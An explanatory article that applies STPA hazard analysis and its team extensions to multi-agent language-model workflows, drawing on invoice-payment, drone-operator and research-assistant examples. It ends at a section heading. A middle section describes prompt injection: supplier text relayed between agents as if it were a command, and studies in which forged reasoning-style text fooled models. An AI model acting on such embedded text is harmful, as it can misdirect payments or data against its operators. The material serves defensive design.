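# Hazard analysis of multi-agent language-model workflows

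## Hazard analysis and multi-agent workflows: the basic ideas

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that examines how a system could cause harm, ideally before it does. Engineers apply it to aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and software. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control, in which a person, a program or a machine gave a wrong command, gave none, or lacked the information to give the right one. The analyst therefore examines every command in a system and all the information that comes back. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the method in a handbook for engineers, with most of its examples from aviation.

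Many AI products now divide a task among several language-model agents that exchange instructions and results. A multi-agent workflow consists of these agents, their tools, the program code and the people who take part. It can do damage even when every agent follows its instructions, because the fault can lie in how the agents direct, inform and check one another. STPA suits faults of this kind. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) proposes it as the first step towards safety rules that software can enforce on agents.

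### Agents and their arrangements

A language model on its own turns text into text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as such a model plus the software that lets it act: tools it can call, a memory, and often a loop in which the model plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and plans again. Because the model picks the next step, an agent is more flexible than ordinary software and harder to predict.

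In a fixed pipeline, the programmer chooses the steps and their order in advance. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tests one for life insurance. One agent reads a summary of the applicant's medical history and selects the relevant chapter of the underwriting manual, a second rates the case using that chapter, and a third issues the final rating.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives automated code review as an example. The orchestrator sends a proposed change to four workers, which check security, test coverage, style and fit with the rest of the program, and then merges their findings into one review. If the security worker finds a flaw in the login code that also matters to the worker checking fit, the orchestrator has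 to pass that finding on. A handoff is the passing of a task, a result or the right to act from one agent to another, and Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear over several handoffs.

Peer agents work without one directing the others. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents with different specialisms that work together to trace the cause of a major operational fault. Commercial tools offer this arrangement too. In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the members of an "agent team" can message each other directly and share a task list.

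Agents can also coordinate through shared state, meaning data that several of them read and write. In a research workflow, one agent might search academic papers, another industry reports and a third patents, and all three might write their findings to the same store. When the first finds an important researcher, the second can look up that researcher's company without waiting for another agent to pass on the name. Products often combine these arrangements, for instance by having an orchestrator's workers share a file.

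### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of hazard analysis look for component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each part in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and traces the effects. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Leveson and Thomas accept that these methods worked well for electromechanical equipment, whose parts behave much the same on the test bench as in the machine. But they object that many accidents in systems that rely heavily on software involve no failed part.

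One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced a false touchdown signal. Engineers knew this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors had behaved as expected and the program had met its specification.

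The handbook also reports that, in all the comparisons so far, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more. The method's own developers wrote that summary, so it deserves some caution. The argument from accidents like the lander's does not depend on these comparisons.

### The four steps on a small example

Reid and colleagues list invoice processing among the uses for agents, and a small invented example of it can illustrate the whole method. A company runs two agents, a reader and a payer. The reader goes through incoming bills and sends the payer each one's supplier, document number, amount, bank account and due date. The payer has instructions to pay every complete entry below €10,000 by its due date. A supplier mails a bill for €8,200 and, two weeks later, emails a reminder for it with a different document number. The reader extracts the details of both documents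 correctly. The payer receives two complete entries below the limit and pays both, so the company pays the same bill twice.

STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that the people affected want to prevent. These need not involve injury. For a hospital pump that lets patients dose their own painkiller, *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) lists both the patient's death and unrelieved pain. The invoice company might list paying money it did not owe (L-1) and a supplier stopping deliveries because it was not paid (L-2).

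A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Here H-1 is that a payment matching no open debt has left the account, which leads to L-1 if the supplier keeps the money. H-2 is that a debt is overdue. Neither hazard mentions an agent. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because an analyst who writes "the reader misreads an amount" at this stage has already settled on a cause and may overlook others. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, a rule that the system must enforce. For H-1, the rule is that every payment must match an open debt.

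The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Anything that issues commands is a controller, its commands are control actions, and the returning information is feedback. Controllers go above what they control, so commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The finance manager, who wrote both agents' instructions, goes at the top. The payer goes above the bank account, with "pay" as its control action and the bank's confirmation as feedback.

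Every controller also has a process model, meaning what it takes to be true about the thing it controls. The handbook uses this to work out what feedback a design needs. The analyst lists the controller's responsibilities, then the information it needs to meet them, then where that information could come from. The payer should pay each debt only once, so it needs information about which debts are still open. The company's ledger holds this information, but the diagram has no arrow from the ledger to the payer. This gap is easy to see in such a small diagram, but an analyst might miss it in a larger one. The remaining steps give the analyst another chance to find it.

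In the third step, the analyst looks for contexts in which each control action would create a hazard. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table shows these four ways for the payer's command.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for "pay" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The payer sends nothing although a debt is due | H-2 |
| Given | The payer pays a debt that an earlier payment settled | H-1 |
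| Too early, too late or out of order | The payer pays before the goods arrive, and they never do | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends | H-1 |

The last row applies only to commands that have a duration, which a single transfer does not. A wrong amount belongs in the second row, since the payer gives the command but with too large or too small a figure. Leveson and Thomas require every entry to include the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The double payment therefore becomes "the payer gives the pay command when an earlier payment has settled the debt [H-1]". The context must describe the actual situation. "When the payer believes the debt is unpaid" would be a cause, and causes belong to the fourth step.

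That step is to build loss scenarios, which are accounts of how the unsafe command could arise and lead to a loss. In the reminder example, the supplier sends a second document for the same debt, the reader passes it on as a new entry, and the payer, which cannot see the ledger, pays the debt twice. A loss can also occur without an unsafe command. For example, the payer orders one transfer, the connection drops, the payment tool repeats the order, and the bank carries out both. The analyst has to look for both kinds of scenario.

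The two scenarios need different fixes. Comparing document numbers would catch the repeated order but not the reminder, which has a new number. Catching the reminder requires matching it against open debts. This basic form of STPA analyzes one controller at a time, so analysts need an extension of it to cover combinations of actions that are hazardous only together.

An FMEA of the same company would probably list a misread amount, a transfer to the wrong account and a service that goes down, all of which are worth finding. The reminder would be hard to find this way, because the reader does its job by reading it correctly and the payer does its job by paying a complete entry. An analyst could write "the reader fails to spot duplicates", but only after noticing that someone ought to spot them, and nobody had given either agent that job. A test of the reader on a thousand bills would count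 the reminder as a success. Reid and colleagues make the general point that combining safe agents does not guarantee that they will be safe together.

Experiments with real models show how much can depend on one missing piece of feedback. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) concerns agents that look up a customer's record and then change it. When the lookup hid a second matching record, or gave only the number of matches, many agents wrote to the record they could see. In a retail test, two customers matched the same search. When the wrong one came up first, agents changed that person's account and disclosed data from it. Listing all the matches made both errors rarer, but even a masked list revealed the other customer's street. A better lookup had the user supply the street and checked it on the server. If the user was truthful, this design ruled out both errors, and agents completed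 nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched. Like the payer's repair, this one changed what the agents could see.

### Messages that could be commands

The arrow between the two agents is the most awkward one in the invoice diagram. The reader agent sends a line such as "Northfield Paper, 4417, €8,200, due 30 June", which could be a report that a bill has arrived, an order to pay it, or data for the files. Aircraft designers seldom have this problem because the signal from a brake pedal has one meaning, whereas agents exchange most things as text. The bill may also contain a sentence like "please pay at once to our new account". If the reader agent copies that sentence into the entry, the payer agent receives the supplier's words in the same form as everything else.

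The difficulty comes from how language models work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that a model receives both instructions and data as tokens, the small units of text it processes, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when a label names a different source. Attacks using text forged in the style of a model's own reasoning succeeded against leading models 60% of the time, while the baseline attacks almost never did.

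Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured how language models respond when instructions from different sources conflict. They gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) short contradictory instructions from sources such as the operator, the user and a tool's output. They kept the wording fixed, varied only how the instructions were delivered, and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

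When one message contained two conflicting instructions, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23 and 63%. In one trial, the operator, the repository settings, the user and a saved note each specified a different style for naming fields, and the model used a fifth style, which came from a tool's output. A search for typical phrases found that at most 2.92% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict.

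The tests used single models and artificial conflicts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents in a working product misread each other. But they give an analyst reason not to assume that the source of a message determines how the receiver treats it, or that a confused receiver will report its confusion.

Developers have tried to settle the matter by rule. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, an orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its workers, so its messages count as instructions. What the workers send back counts as information, including any instructions inside it. In the invoice company, the same line of text from the reader to the payer is an instruction if the reader runs the payer as its worker, and information if the two are peers under the finance manager. Anthropic concedes that roles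 are sometimes ambiguous or clear only from context. The rule also describes intended behaviour, and the experiments above suggest that an analyst should not assume models will behave as intended.

A designer can also mark the type of each message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a format with labels such as "inform", "request" and "query". These labels help people who read the logs and programs that route messages. But in the guide's code, the label becomes a line of text in the receiving model's input, and the model may give it too little weight.

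Zhang and colleagues go further and split each agent's output into a control part and a data part. The control part holds a few fields, such as which worker acts next, each with a fixed set of permitted values, and the data part holds free text. The program acts only on the control part, after checking that its values are valid. This stops a stray phrase in the text from redirecting the workflow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a valid value can still be wrong. For example, the check would accept "pay" for a debt that has already been settled.

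### Which arrows to draw

Leveson and Thomas advise the analyst to decide whether one component controls another by looking at goals, supervision and authority. A controller makes decisions to reach a goal, monitors what it controls and can step in. A component can cause a reaction without being a controller. For example, a high temperature reading may make a controller switch on a fan, but the reading is feedback. A controller also doesn't need to be obeyed every time. Air traffic control directs pilots even though a pilot may refuse an instruction for safety reasons. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges the controllers to respond, but isn't commanding them. The analyst draws a separate arrow for information that is neither a command nor feedback, often horizontally between controllers on the same level.

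By this test the reader does not control the payer. It has no goal concerning payments, does not watch what the payer does and cannot stop it. The finance manager decided that complete entries lead to payment. The analyst therefore draws arrows down from the manager to each agent for commands, and a horizontal arrow from the reader to the payer for bill details. If the reader instead decided which bills to pay and the payer only carried out those decisions, the arrow between them would point down. The analyst can represent shared state in the same way by placing the store below the agents that use it and treating their writes as control actions and the data they read as feedback.

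The handbook plays down mistakes here because, if an analyst draws a command as feedback, the third step will miss it but the fourth will usually identify the same scenario as missing or delayed feedback. That is reassuring when an arrow has one correct meaning. Between agents, however, the meaning can change from one message to the next, and the receiver can interpret a message differently from the sender. It makes sense to draw each arrow as the designers intended and then treat misinterpretation as a separate cause.

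STPA already covers this. The handbook's list of ways control can go wrong includes a part that responds as if it had received a command that no controller sent, and a controller that receives correct information but misinterprets it. A payer that treats a report as an order to pay is an example of the first, and a payer that files a real order as information, leaving the supplier unpaid, is an example of the second.

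## Aircraft and drone teams: analysing several controllers at once

Basic STPA analyses one controller's command at a time. In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, autopilots and drones often act on the same aircraft or in the same airspace, so whether one controller's command is safe can depend on what another is doing. Aviation engineers encountered this problem years before products with teams of language-model agents appeared. Two doctoral theses that Leveson supervised at MIT extended STPA to teams of controllers. Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) introduced STPA-Coordination, and Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) introduced STPA-Teaming.

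### Why one command at a time is not enough

Suppose two operators share a drone, and each can order it to track a vehicle or to land. An analyst working through the four types of unsafe control action will write "operator A does not give the land command when the battery is nearly empty". Whether this is hazardous depends on operator B. If B orders the landing, A's omission is harmless and may even be correct.

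The analyst can repair the entry by adding B's omission to the context, so ordinary STPA can describe the hazard, but it offers no procedure for finding the omission. The analyst has to think of B unprompted, and of every other member in a larger team. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, call STPA powerful but say that it needs more guidance for interactions of this kind. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) already treats coordination among controllers as a class of accident causes, but analysts lacked a way to search for them.

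Analysing controllers one at a time can also lead to bad fixes. The entry about A produces a rule that A must order a landing when the battery runs low, and the matching entry about B produces the same rule for B. If both operators follow these rules, they may send the drone to different landing sites.

### Coordination elements and the Patriot shootdowns

Johnson starts from the premise that when decisions depend on one another, safety depends partly on coordination. STPA-Coordination therefore adds steps in which the analyst examines how coordination could lead to an unsafe command. To guide the analyst, Johnson provides four cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding.

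For the shared drone, the analyst checks which operator may order a landing (authority), whether the one who sees the battery warning passes it on (communication), and whether the one who gave the order learns that the drone obeyed (feedback). The analyst also checks whether each operator can foresee what the other operator and the drone will do (predictability), and whether both interpret information the same way (common understanding). Common understanding would fail if one operator took "low battery" to mean ten minutes of flight and the other took it to mean two.

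In *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) warn against equating coordination with communication. Two operators can talk constantly and still each expect the other to land the drone. Two drivers at a junction coordinate without speaking because both know who has right of way.

Johnson made a matching extension of CAST, an accident-investigation method based on the same theory as STPA, and tried it on a friendly-fire accident from the 2003 Iraq war. That spring, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and that the US Navy lost an F/A-18C and its pilot in a similar incident on 2 April.

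An Army briefing on lessons from the war described the difficulty of telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. It rated electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). This is a coordination problem as well as an equipment problem, because a crew that cannot trust its equipment needs to learn from people outside the battery which friendly aircraft are nearby.

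Johnson compared the results of the extended method with the official investigation reports and concluded that it had advantages in identifying what influenced the accident and in generating recommendations. This conclusion should be treated cautiously because Johnson both devised the method and applied it, already knowing the accident's outcome. The comparison with official reports also cannot separate the benefit of the new coordination steps from that of Leveson's accident theory, which McCarthy had already used without those steps to examine the Tornado shootdown.

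An analyst's findings also depend on where the method directs attention. Ding (2024) examines four military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, and looks for causes in software design decisions made sometimes decades earlier, under an acquisition process that gave the eventual users little say. This account is compatible with Johnson's, since a poorly designed display could well be the reason two crews failed to coordinate. But an analyst who looked only at exchanges between the people on duty would miss the design problem.

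Johnson's second case examined the introduction of unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations. It is closer to the normal use of hazard analysis, which is to find hazards in advance, and so avoids the problem of hindsight. Compared with an official hazard analysis, STPA-Coordination gave additional insight into hazardous coordination scenarios and produced further recommendations. The comparison does not show how many of the extra scenarios would ever occur.

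The analysis takes time. Pennington and colleagues modelled a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a crewed fighter, and needed 54 hours in total. They noted that the later steps demanded more creativity and more knowledge of the system, neither of which a checklist provides. In a thesis, Matarazzo derived 139 design constraints from a single relationship in which one party directs another in an autonomous space system. The number of constraints is little guide to safety until somebody decides which ones matter and what enforcing them would take.

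### Nine ways in which teams share control

Kopeikin instead began by cataloguing what team members do with and for one another, and listed nine "collaborative dynamics". The table explains each one, using the two drone operators as an example.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers have compatible pictures of the situation | Both operators know that the battery is low |
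| Lateral coordination | Controllers adjust their actions to each other | They agree which of them will order the landing |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller completes another's loop of command and feedback | A orders the landing and B confirms touchdown |
| Shared authority | Several controllers may act on the same process | Either operator may order a landing |
| Transfer of authority | One controller passes authority to another | A hands the drone to B at the end of a shift |
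| Dynamic authority | The right to give a command changes during the work | Below a certain charge, only B may command the drone |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The question of who directs whom changes | B takes over as team leader |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers or controlled parts join and leave | A third operator arrives with another drone |
| Dynamic connectivity | The links between members change | A loses radio contact |

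Kopeikin and colleagues build these dynamics into the control structure. A controller's process model ordinarily describes the thing it controls, but in their diagrams each controller also has a model of its collaborators, other controllers and the environment. Operator A can therefore cause a crash by being wrong about operator B, even when A is right about the drone.

They also sort interactions along seven dimensions: the types of controller (people, machines or both), the hierarchy, whether intentions are cooperative or adversarial, how widely members are connected, how they exchange information, how roles come about, and whether the members were developed together or first meet in the field. Information can pass through messages, but a controller can also silently observe a partner or predict what the partner will do.

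One example is ACAS X, a system that warns flight crews of an impending collision. When two aircraft approach each other, their onboard systems coordinate with each other as peers. If both systems told their crews to climb, each instruction would look reasonable in its own cockpit, but the aircraft could still collide.

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature and found that systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those in operation. They caution that the sample does not represent all systems. Still, it suggests that aviation itself has little operating experience with the most team-like designs. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, NASA researchers Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) argue that safe teams of people and machines with unconventional roles require a suitable body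 of knowledge from reproducible research.

### Counting the combinations

STPA-Teaming replaces the single unsafe control action with an unsafe combination, which is a set of actions or omissions by two or more controllers that is hazardous when taken together. The analyst can list the candidate combinations mechanically. In the drone example, A and B each choose whether to order tracking and whether to order landing, which gives 2⁴ = 16 patterns. The next table shows all of them for a drone whose battery is nearly empty.

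| | B gives nothing | B orders tracking | B orders landing | B orders both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives nothing** | No landing | No landing | Landing | Conflict |
| **A orders tracking** | No landing | No landing | Conflict | Conflict |
| **A orders landing** | Landing | Conflict | Two landing orders | Conflict |
| **A orders both** | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |

Only two of the 16 patterns are plainly safe. Two landing orders are safe if they name the same site. In four patterns nobody orders a landing, and in nine the drone receives simultaneous orders to track and to land. Some of these are far-fetched, such as both operators giving both orders, but listing them ensures that the analyst considers them before discarding them.

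Kopeikin's procedure examines gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. A gap exists when nobody gives a necessary command, perhaps because each operator leaves it to the other. An overlap exists when, for example, both operators order the drone to land, but at different sites. A transfer goes wrong if operator A stops watching the drone before operator B starts. In a mismatch, the operators act on different ideas of who may do what. For example, A may keep giving orders that B believes are B's to give.

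Most faults in a transfer are timing faults, which the table leaves out. Kopeikin and colleagues handle timing by comparing when actions start and end. Either of two actions can come first, and the relevant moment for each can be its start or its end, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orderings. For example, the drone has no one in charge if A's watch ends before B's starts, and has two people in charge for a while if B's watch starts before A's ends. This overlap may be what a careful handover requires, or it may produce contradictory orders.

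The number of patterns grows quickly. If each of *n* controllers can give any of *k* commands, there are *n* × *k* yes-or-no choices and 2^(*n* × *k*) patterns, so each added controller multiplies the total by 2^*k*. Three controllers with three commands have 512 patterns, and five controllers with four commands have more than a million. The analyst must also judge each pattern in context. The same 16 patterns would need a fresh assessment if the battery were full, because a landing order might then be the mistake.

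Kopeikin limits this growth with an algorithm based on abstraction, which means setting aside detail that does not yet matter. The algorithm also automates part of the search. In the drone table, for example, the 16 cells fall into four groups if the analyst asks only whether anyone orders tracking and whether anyone orders landing: neither (one cell), only tracking (three), only landing (three) and both (nine). The number of groups is 2 to the power of *k*, however many controllers there are.

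| Controllers | Commands | All patterns | Does anyone give each command? | Does nobody, one controller or several give it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 64 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 512 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 16 | 81 |

Coarse grouping can obscure hazards. The pattern with two landing orders is in the same group as the two plainly safe ones, so an analyst who looked no further would miss the overlap. Distinguishing whether nobody, one controller or several controllers act reveals the overlap but produces more groups, as the last column shows. Even this finer division would not reveal that the wrong operator gave the order. The analyst therefore has to examine the patterns within a group individually wherever the hazard depends on who acts, and needs knowledge of the system to recognise those places.

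### From a combination to its causes

After listing the dangerous combinations, the analyst works out how each could happen by considering what each controller might have decided and why. The analyst starts with causes inside the controller, such as a wrong model of the drone, then uses the nine dynamics as prompts to find causes that lie between controllers. The analyst handles the remaining causes last, including those in command and feedback paths, much as in ordinary STPA.

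In the case where nobody orders a landing, A sees the battery warning and radios B, whose job is to land the drone. B's radio is down, so the message never arrives. A hears no objection and moves on to other work. Lateral coordination, connectivity and the missing confirmation from B all contribute to the failure. A suitable safety constraint would be that whoever reports a low battery remains responsible for the landing until the other operator confirms taking over. An analysis of A alone might produce only the advice to report warnings promptly, even though A had already done so.

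Kopeikin tested the method on a team of manned and unmanned aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not identified. This is some evidence that the prompts are useful, but Kopeikin knew what the new method was supposed to find, and a second analysis of any complicated system is likely to find something the first missed. A fairer test would give two groups of analysts the same system and the same number of hours, with only one group using the extension.

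Others have at least been able to use STPA-Teaming. Bishop's thesis, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), also from Leveson's group at MIT, applied it to aircraft that exchange data by laser. A laser link needs a clear line of sight and precise pointing, so aircraft in flight have to coordinate closely to establish and keep it. Bishop found that the link could be lost through component failures, faulty decisions inside a controller, and flawed coordination between controllers. The system was still an early concept, so its design was easy to change.

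### Drone operators who mistook the status of a command

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, researchers in Norway applied STPA-Coordination to a certification course for the Valkyrie drone system, where they could observe real operators (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026). The five-day course consisted of a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Participants managed up to three drones and alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks and monitored the scene, and vehicle operator, who handled launch, landing and batteries.

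Operators occasionally misjudged whether a command carried authority or came from a peer, especially while they were switching roles. As a result, tasks started late and expectations diverged. This is the human version of the ambiguous line in the invoice company, which could be read as an order or as information. Commands were worded as clearly during a switch as before it, but nothing in them showed that the speaker's standing had changed.

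More communication would not necessarily have helped. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" worked, but during flights with several drones they sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor the system would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its assigned task. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the interface show the status of each task and the authority behind each command, and that training include more demanding scenarios.

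The data behind these findings are thin. The analysis centres on two sessions on 1 February 2024, one interrupted by strong gusts and the other completed in poor visibility under low cloud. Stensrud and colleagues give neither the number of operators nor a count of the errors, so it is unclear how often "occasionally" means. They write that the resulting constraints and training directly improved clarity of authority, but they report no before-and-after measurements. They also claim that the method achieved a completeness that ad hoc analysis could not, but they did not run an ad hoc analysis for comparison.

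The study does show that the confusion can occur among trained people using a purpose-built interface. In both sessions the operators complied with the syllabus and the operational guidelines, so a check on whether everyone followed instructions would have found nothing wrong, as with the reader and the payer in the invoice example.

### From flight crews to language-model agents

Researchers have already applied ordinary STPA, which is used in aviation, to advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that the method can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. Whether the extensions for teams can also be applied to AI depends on how closely a group of agents resembles a flight crew.

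Most of the nine dynamics have obvious counterparts in language-model workflows. A handoff transfers authority when the receiver gains the right to act. An orchestrator that starts workers mid-task and later shuts them down creates dynamic membership, and a worker that divides its part among further agents changes the hierarchy. When one agent writes a program and another runs the tests, the tester closes the loop for the writer. Authority can also be dynamic, since agents can gain and lose permission to use tools during a task.

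Shared authority is common because several agents can often write to the same file, and the eight orderings are useful here. For example, agent A opens a file and begins to edit it. Agent B, which had opened the file earlier, saves a change. A then saves its own version, based on the old text, and overwrites B's change. Both edits may be correct. B's change is lost because A's edit started before B's ended, and a list of each agent's possible mistakes would probably not include that overlap.

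Cognitive alignment also applies to language-model agents, but it is harder to achieve. Two pilots look through the same windscreen and can hear each other hesitate, while agents share only what a message, a file or a tool's output puts into their context, the text a model has before it when it responds. Even the purpose of a task can get lost as it passes between agents. McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, ask whether an AI system can interpret a person's intent, and they treat intent together with rules and transfers of authority.

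Connectivity is the part of the aircraft and drone analysis that applies least well to language-model agents. Agents in a data centre seldom lose their connection, although a call to another agent can time out. But a message can arrive intact and later drop out of the receiver's context when the software shortens that context to make room. A delivery receipt would not reveal this loss, and an analyst who copied the aviation diagram would miss it by checking only whether the link works.

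The assumptions behind the counting are less secure, because the analyst needs to know the number of controllers, *n*, to calculate 2 to the power of *n* × *k*. Kopeikin and colleagues allow for roles that change or arise ad hoc, so their framework can describe a workflow in which an orchestrator creates new workers as it runs. But the analyst still has no fixed value for *n* in such a workflow. The coarser groups still work, because the analyst can ask whether nobody, one agent or several agents give a command however many workers there are.

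The list of commands is a bigger obstacle. A drone operator's interface offers a limited set of orders, but some agents can run arbitrary commands on a computer, and a message in ordinary language can request almost anything. A designer can restore a finite list by giving agents narrow tools, as in the invoice company, where the payer can only make payments. Otherwise the analyst has to group actions by effect, for example by treating every way of deleting customer data as a single command. Grouping keeps the number of commands manageable, but it covers only the effects the analyst has thought of, which weakens the main attraction of a mechanical enumeration.

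People in aviation also compensate for gaps in a design. A pilot who receives a strange instruction can query it, and the Norwegian operators could discuss their misunderstandings with an instructor and do better on the next flight. Stensrud and colleagues therefore propose clearer displays and better training. Language models are less likely to compensate, since the models that Laddha and colleagues tested rarely pointed out a conflict between instructions. A label such as "from your supervisor" is like a clearer display, but a model may ignore it. For commands that can do serious damage, it is safer to have ordinary program code check the sender's authority to give them before the receiving agent can carry them out.

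## A research assistant with one lead agent and several workers

STPA-Teaming is easiest to apply when the analyst can count the controllers and list their commands. A research assistant nearly meets this condition because one agent divides up a question and a few workers search for answers with tools that mainly read data. The Research feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude is a commercial system of this type. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes its design and the faults of its early versions.

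### How the Research system works

The user's question goes to an orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it in a memory outside its context, because the software truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens and could cut off the plan. It then starts workers, usually three to five at once, and gives each a research task. Each worker searches, judges the results, refines its next search and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more workers. When the lead agent has enough information, a citation agent goes through the report and the source documents to find the passage that supports each claim. The user then receives the report with its citations.

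Each worker has its own context, so the team can read far more text than one model could hold at once. The workers then condense what they have read for the lead agent. Anthropic describes search as essentially a matter of compression, and this compression accounts for much of the design's benefit and some of its hazards. When a worker condenses fifty pages into one, the lead agent doesn't see what was left out.

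On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the work, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. Anthropic's post gives no absolute scores, so the gain could be, for example, from 20 points to 38 or from 50 to 95.

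The team also costs more to run because it uses more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Part of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more, and only a comparison with equal token budgets could separate that from the benefit of dividing the work. Anthropic recommends such teams for valuable tasks that split into parallel parts and advises against them where agents depend heavily on each other's work.

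### Duplicated work, gaps and fifty workers

At first the lead agent gave its workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker explored the 2021 car chip crisis while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 workers for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and let agents distract each other with too many updates.

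The categories of STPA fit these faults well. Starting 50 workers for a simple question is a command given when the context does not call for it, and an endless search is a command that stays in force too long. Having two workers study the 2025 supply chains is an overlap, and any part of the shortage that no worker studied is a gap. But Anthropic found such faults without STPA, by watching agents work step by step in simulations. The categories therefore cover faults that real systems have, but this does not show that an analyst using STPA would have predicted them.

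Anthropic corrected the faults mainly by improving the prompts. The lead agent must now give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Its prompt also contains rules for matching effort to the question. Under these rules, a simple factual question needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may need two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten workers. In a passage from Anthropic's published prompts quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), the lead agent typically starts three workers at once unless the question is straightforward.

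Prompts make a fault less likely but do not rule it out. A lead agent with scaling rules in its prompt can still start 50 workers, whereas a limit of ten in the program code would prevent this. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent can alter the workers' behaviour unpredictably, so a prompt that fixes one fault may introduce another.

Testing has limits as well. Anthropic started with about 20 questions and used a language model to grade the answers for factual accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and use of tools. Human testers still had to point out that the agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. The completeness criterion covers what the user requested, so if a hospital asks which pump to buy without mentioning recalls, an answer that omits them could pass.

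### Details lost between agents

In the June 2025 system, the lead agent waited for a whole group of workers to finish before continuing. It could not redirect a worker while it was working, the workers could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could delay the whole system. Anthropic accepted these limits because they simplified coordination. In its programming tool Claude Code, by contrast, the main agent keeps working while workers search in the background and return results, according to Anthropic's 2026 guide to coordination patterns.

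Running workers in the background does not prevent the loss of details when agents repeatedly summarise each other's reports. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each summary has a 90% chance of preserving a particular caveat, independently of the others. After four summaries, the caveat survives with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A loss that looks tolerable in each agent can therefore become serious across a workflow.

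The 2025 post compares the problem to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. As a remedy, Anthropic has workers save their full output in external storage and pass the lead agent a short reference to it. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) describes a similar system, in which specialist agents never communicate directly. They write results to files and return references with descriptive data, so people can trace each output to the agent that produced it. Saving the output preserves the original text, but this only helps if an agent or a person reads the file.

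Another option is to add a verifier, an agent that checks the work. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether an output is good will approve whatever it gets, so the developers have to decide what it should check. A hazard analysis can supply the criteria, since its safety constraints describe what a safe result must contain.

### A hospital asks which infusion pump to buy

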